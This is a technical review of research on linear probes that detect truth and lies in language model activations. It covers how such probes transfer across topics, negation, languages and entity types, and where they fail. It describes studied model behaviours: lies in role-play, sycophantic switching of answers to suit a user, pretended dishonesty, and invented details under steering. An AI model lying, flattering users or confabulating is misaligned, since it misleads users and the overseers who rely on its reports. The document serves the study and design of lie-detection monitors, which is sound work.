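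### From number comparisons to Spanish vocabulary

In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) wrote sets of simple true and false statements, such as "The city of Denver is in Vietnam". Each set covered one topic and used one sentence pattern. They recorded LLaMA-2's activations at the end of each statement, trained probes on one or two sets and tested them on the others. In the 13- and 70-billion-parameter models, probes trained on number comparisons ("Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four") were over 95% accurate on statements about the meanings of Spanish words.

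This is good evidence that the direction carries over, but not that the threshold does, because Marks and Tegmark subtracted each set's own average from its activations and used probes with no offset. In a set with equal numbers of true and false statements, this places the threshold midway between the two groups, even if their positions differ from those in other sets. A deployed probe has no balanced set from which to compute that average.

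The probes could also have been detecting how likely the text was, because true statements about cities tend to be likely. To check this, Marks and Tegmark trained probes to separate likely from unlikely text that stated no facts. These probes did worse than chance at separating true from false statements in datasets where true statements tend to be unlikely, so the truth probes must detect something more than likelihood.

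Their steering results are less clear. They added truth directions derived from the city statements to the activations for false Spanish statements. A score of 0 meant no change, and 1 meant the model labelled the false statements true as confidently as it did true ones. In the 13-billion-parameter model, the difference-in-means direction scored 0.77 and the logistic-regression direction only 0.13, although the two kinds of probe had similar accuracy. But a difference in means between likely and unlikely text scored 0.70, so most of the 0.77 may have little to do with truth.

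### Why "not" broke the probes

Levinstein and Herrmann had already shown that an earlier truth probe, trained on affirmative statements, failed on statements containing "not". Marks and Tegmark's plots for the 13-billion-parameter model showed that the false-to-true directions for city statements and for their negations were opposite in early layers, at right angles in middle layers and aligned in later ones. To explain this, they suggested that the model also represents whether two things are closely associated, as Paris and France are. Close association correlates with truth in affirmative statements like "Paris is in France" and with falsehood in negated ones like "Paris is not in France", so a probe trained only on affirmative statements picks up both features.

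Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, turned this into a formula. They approximated the activation for a statement as

activation ≈ topic average + τG + τpP

where τ is 1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and p is 1 for affirmative statements and −1 for negated ones. G is a general truth direction, and P is a direction whose meaning reverses when the statement contains "not". The step from false to true is then 2(G + P) for affirmative statements and 2(G − P) for negated ones. If G and P are at right angles, the cosine between the two steps is

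(|G|² − |P|²) / (|G|² + |P|²)

This is close to −1 when P is much longer than G, 0 when the lengths are equal, and close to 1 when G is much longer than P. Marks and Tegmark saw the pattern across layers that one would expect if G grows relative to P as the model processes the statement.

Training a probe on both affirmative and negated statements cancels P, the truth direction that flips sign under negation, and leaves G, the one that doesn't, since (G + P) + (G − P) = 2G. Bürger and colleagues tested G in Llama 3 8B by leaving one of six topics out of training at a time, in both its affirmative and negated versions. G classified both versions of the missing topic accurately, while P did well on the affirmative statements but got nearly every negated one wrong.

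### The threshold for a new kind of statement

For these tests, Bürger and colleagues also centred each topic on its own average. They then built a complete detector, TTPD, whose threshold must be set without using the new data. TTPD multiplies the reading along G by the square root of the statement's length in tokens, because readings shrink in longer statements, and adjusts the threshold using a second reading that detects negation. The table compares TTPD's accuracy with that of ordinary logistic regression and of CCS, which finds a direction from pairs of opposite statements without truth labels.

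| Method | Unseen topics | Statements joined by "and" or "or" | Lies in role-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| TTPD | 93.9% | 75.1% | 95% |
| Logistic regression | 94.5% | 70.2% | 79% |
| CCS | 82.3% | 69.7% | 73% |

The role-play test came closest to real use. In one scenario, the model plays an estate agent who needs to sell a house with termites, and a buyer asks about bugs. The test used 49 clear lies and 55 clear truthful replies, all written by the model. Logistic regression matched TTPD on new topics but was 16 points worse on this test, so success across topics didn't predict success at detecting role-play lies.

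A misplaced threshold could account for much of the drop on "and" and "or". Suppose the probe's scores for true and false statements form bell curves whose averages are 3 standard deviations apart. With the threshold halfway between them, accuracy is 93%. If both curves move 1.5 standard deviations in the same direction but the threshold doesn't, accuracy falls to 75%, because half the statements in one group are now misclassified. The AUROC, which doesn't depend on the threshold, stays at 0.98. Bürger and colleagues say that different types of statement need different thresholds, and they found that a direction trained on affirmative and negated statements still ranked statements joined by "and" or "or" well. Measuring accuracy with the threshold refitted to joined statements would show how much of the drop this explains.

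### Newer tests on lies and deception

In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) trained probes on Llama 3.3 70B with five kinds of truth: definitional, empirical, logical, ethical and fictional ("Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor"). Each probe had an AUROC above 0.95 on its own kind and also did well on the other four. But on two kinds of lie, the AUROC was only about 0.55 (chance is 0.5).

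One behavior Ying and colleagues studied was sycophantic lying. The model answered a science or mathematics question, then answered it again after a user with claimed expertise suggested another answer. They counted a switch to the user's answer as a lie. But the user may have persuaded the model, in which case a truth probe would be right not to flag the new answer. Probes trained on this data could tell switched answers from kept ones, so the model represents some difference between them, though not necessarily that the new answer is false.

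In the other, the model was prompted to pretend to be dishonest, and true statements counted as lies because they went against what the user expected. A probe trained on this data scored 0.28 on ordinary truth. Reversing its output would give 0.72, so the direction carries information about truth. The poor score comes partly from how lies are defined in the test.

Chat training seems to make truth probes transfer less well to sycophantic lies. Probes trained on definitional, empirical, logical and fictional truth had an AUROC of 0.74 on sycophantic lies in the base version of the 70-billion-parameter model, but 0.62 in the chat version. A team that built its probe on a base model could therefore overestimate how well it will work on the released chat model.

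Ying and colleagues also found a much better predictor of transfer than ordinary cosine similarity. For probes with weights w_A and w_B, it is

(w_Aᵀ Σ w_B) / (√(w_Aᵀ Σ w_A) × √(w_Bᵀ Σ w_B))

where Σ is the covariance of the activations in the test data. It explained 98% of the variation in AUROC across pairs of datasets, compared with 56% for the cosine. Written out, the formula is simply the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test examples. The cosine also counts dimensions in which the activations barely vary, which can't affect either score. That probably explains some of the loose links between cosine and behaviour elsewhere in this research. The new measure has a practical limit, though. It needs w_B, a probe already trained on labelled examples from the target, so it can't warn a team about a kind of lie that nobody has labelled yet.

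Changes in format can also break a probe. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) compared eight published probes and found that one trained on bare factual statements can perform poorly in a chat. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) cites a result in which a change of style alone reduced probes on a 27-billion-parameter model to chance. It also explains that if the correct answer in the training data is always the one the model is told to give, a probe can fit the data perfectly by learning either property. A probe trained on mixed contexts scored perfectly at recovering the truth from the same activations, so the failure came from the training examples and not from what the model represents.

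A perfect transfer score can also be misleading. *Rift* (2026) trained a lie probe on Qwen2.5-1.5B with 12 facts from one subject (geography, science or history) and tested it on the other two, with an AUROC of 1.0 in every case. The paper acknowledges that the probe may have learned the template used to produce the lies, which was the same in every subject.

Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, proposes a way to check for this. It compares a probe with a floor, which is how well simple features of the input already predict the answer, and a ceiling, which is the best that anyone could do with the whole input:

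share of headroom = (probe score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

If wording alone separates lies from honest replies, a baseline that uses only the text can also score perfectly, so a probe's perfect score is not evidence about deception. Garg rechecked four influential probing studies, including one on truth, against a text-only baseline. Some of their claims held up, but the text largely explained others.

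### Truth in other languages

In *Exploring Multilingual Probing in Large Language Models*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) translated the city statements into 15 languages and trained a separate probe in each. The table shows accuracy for two of their five models, with each probe tested in the language it was trained on.

| Model | English | German | Chinese | Hindi | Burmese | Oriya | Tamil |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
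| Gemma-7B | 99% | 99% | 76% | 76% | 81% | 54% | 70% |
| Qwen-7B | 99% | 98% | 88% | 50% | 44% | 45% | 39% |

Accuracy is generally lower in languages with less text, though Gemma did better in Burmese than in Chinese. Probe similarity follows the same trend. In a smaller Qwen model, with hotel reviews instead of city statements, the German and French directions had a cosine similarity above 0.6 with the English one in most layers, while the Tamil, Telugu and Oriya directions typically stayed below 0.3.

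Those low cosines are hard to interpret, because the direction of a probe that fails in its own language is mostly noise. *The Score Is Not the Structure* (2026) makes the same point about transfer. Of its grammar probes in 17 languages, four scored at or below chance in the language they were trained on, so they had nothing to transfer.

Qwen's 39% in Tamil is also too low to be guessing, since guessing on about 300 statements should give between 44% and 56%. One possible cause is how the data was split into training and test sets. If a city appears in one true and one false statement, and only the false one is in the training set, a probe that memorises the city as false will get the true one wrong. Putting both statements in the same set would prevent this. Testing the English probe on Tamil statements would also be informative, but Li and colleagues compared only the directions.

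In *Fair Fact-Checking*, Ahmad, Seyedin and colleagues (2026) asked eight models whether 1,500 claims were true, in English and seven other widely used languages. A model's verdict is a linear function of its last layer's activations, with the same weights in every language. In Llama-3B, the verdict had an AUROC of 0.857 in English but 0.523 in Arabic, even though a linear probe on the Arabic activations in a middle layer reached 0.871. The model therefore represented whether the Arabic claims were true, but its output layer couldn't extract that information.

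Their remedy moves the activations to fit the reader. With μ as each language's average activation and R as a rotation, it applies

h′ = (h − μ_Arabic)R + μ_English

at up to three layers. Ahmad and colleagues fitted the rotation on 750 claims available in both languages, without using truth labels except to choose the layers. The AUROC for Arabic rose from 0.523 to 0.841. Averaged over all models and languages, rotation alone produced 74% of the full gain and shifting alone 43%, so the languages seem to differ in direction as well as position. It doesn't always work, as Arabic in DeepSeek-67B improved only from 0.642 to 0.658.

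These figures again measure ranking. To calculate accuracy, Ahmad and colleagues set a separate threshold for each language, at the median reading in that language's training data. An English threshold could be less accurate in other languages, much as the English floor on the Assistant Axis was too high for the other 30 languages.

### Known and unknown entities

A model can also state a falsehood because it has nothing to recall. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for features in Gemma 2 that separate names the model knows from names it doesn't, across basketball players, films, cities and songs. They called an entity known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and unknown if it got them all wrong. For each sparse-autoencoder feature and each type of entity, they calculated

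separation = share of known entities that activate it − share of unknown entities that activate it

and reversed the subtraction when looking for features of unknown entities. They then ranked the features by their worst separation across the four types. A feature that scores 0.9 on three types and 0.1 on the fourth therefore loses to one that scores 0.5 on all four. The best features came from the middle layers. One of them fires on "Michael Joordan", and its counterpart for known entities fires on "Michael Jordan".

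Unlike AUROC, this score tests the threshold, because a feature counts as active above zero for every entity type. But the selection used all four types, so the score doesn't show how well the features would work on a fifth. Ferrando and colleagues gave examples with other entity types, and found that the unknown-entity features fired more often on the titles of 283 songs released after the models' training data ended. A stricter test would choose the feature on three types and measure its separation on the fourth.

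They then steered the chat version of Gemma 2 2B while it answered 100 questions about unknown entities. Strengthening the unknown-entity feature made it decline nearly all of them, for every type of entity. Removing that feature's direction from the weights greatly reduced refusals, so the model seems to rely on it when declining to answer. Strengthening the known-entity feature reduced refusals slightly and could make the model invent details about Wilson Brown, a player who doesn't exist. The added vector was about twice as long as a typical activation, but they used ten random features at the same strength as a control. The effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

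The unknown-entity feature seems to work by reducing how much later attention heads attend to the entity's name, which stops them from retrieving facts about the entity. The autoencoder was trained on the base model, and the feature also carried over to the chat model. Training the chat model to decline questions therefore probably used a signal already present in the base model.

Brzezinka (2026), in *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?*, tested transfer more directly in four Polish models. The test used 42 famous and 42 invented names each for athletes, cities, writers and musicians. Brzezinka trained a probe on one type of entity and tested it on each of the others.

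| Model size (parameters) | 1.5B | 4.5B | 7B | 11B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean AUROC on the other types | 0.987 | 0.959 | 0.919 | 0.931 |
| Famous athletes described correctly in all five answers, out of 42 | 0 | 2 | 10 | 19 |

Transfer dropped sharply only when cities were involved, mostly because the Polish prompts asked "who is" about people and "what is" about cities. When Brzezinka asked "What do you know about" both cities and writers, transfer to cities rose to at least 0.999 in every model. Probes trained on cities still did somewhat worse on the people, at 0.82 to 0.98. Without the matched prompts, the drop would have looked like evidence that models represent familiar places and familiar people differently.

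The second row of the table shows why a familiarity probe can't replace a truth probe. The smallest model separated famous names from invented ones almost perfectly, but there was no famous athlete it described correctly on every attempt. The models also made little use of the signal, declining only 2 of 2,520 questions about athletes. Ferrando and colleagues likewise needed a different feature to predict wrong answers in a small Gemma chat model. That feature reached an AUROC of only 0.73, and they calibrated its threshold on separate data.

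### Training on several members and leaving one out

A probe trained on one topic mixes what all topics share with what belongs to that topic alone. Suppose each topic's false-to-true step is s + eᵢ, where s is the shared part and eᵢ is an equally long part of its own, all at right angles. Averaging the steps for n topics gives s plus the mean of the eᵢ, and the cosine of that average with s is

1 / √(1 + 1/n)

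This is 0.71 for one topic, 0.89 for four and 0.97 for sixteen. Adding topics dilutes what is specific to each, and adding a topic's negations cancels P. Real data fit this pattern reasonably well. Ying and colleagues cite work by Liu and colleagues in which probes trained on a single dataset lost about 25% of their accuracy on others, while probes trained on more than 40 datasets transferred robustly.

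Ying and colleagues' joint probe did well on every kind of truth and lie they tested, including sycophancy. They conclude that a general truth direction exists, but they trained the probe on all of those kinds. Suppose the activations consist of three numbers, and each of three kinds of lie changes a different number and leaves the other two at zero. The probe (1, 1, 1) detects all three kinds, although they have nothing in common. A probe trained without the third kind would be (1, 1, 0) and would give every example of that kind the same score. To tell whether a probe has found a shared feature or combined separate ones, researchers therefore have to test it on a kind they left out of training.

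In Llama 3.1 8B, Ying and colleagues found that steering along directions specific to one dataset raised the odds of a correct answer over a wrong one by about 5% on average, while steering along the general direction lowered them by about 7%. They suggest that the general direction may be a sum of specific ones, useful for monitoring but not for control. The experiment gives some support for this, but both effects are small and the test covered only factual questions.

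A fair test excludes the held-out member from the training examples and from every choice about the probe, including its layer and threshold. It also excludes close relatives, as Bürger and colleagues did when they left out a topic's negated statements along with its affirmative ones. The team then needs three scores on the held-out member: the probe's AUROC, its accuracy at the old threshold, and its accuracy after a few labelled examples have been used to reset the threshold. If the AUROC is high but accuracy at the old threshold is poor, resetting the threshold may be enough, as it often was for Aziz and colleagues' harmfulness direction. If the AUROC is near 0.5, no threshold will help, and the team needs either a different probe or training data from that member.
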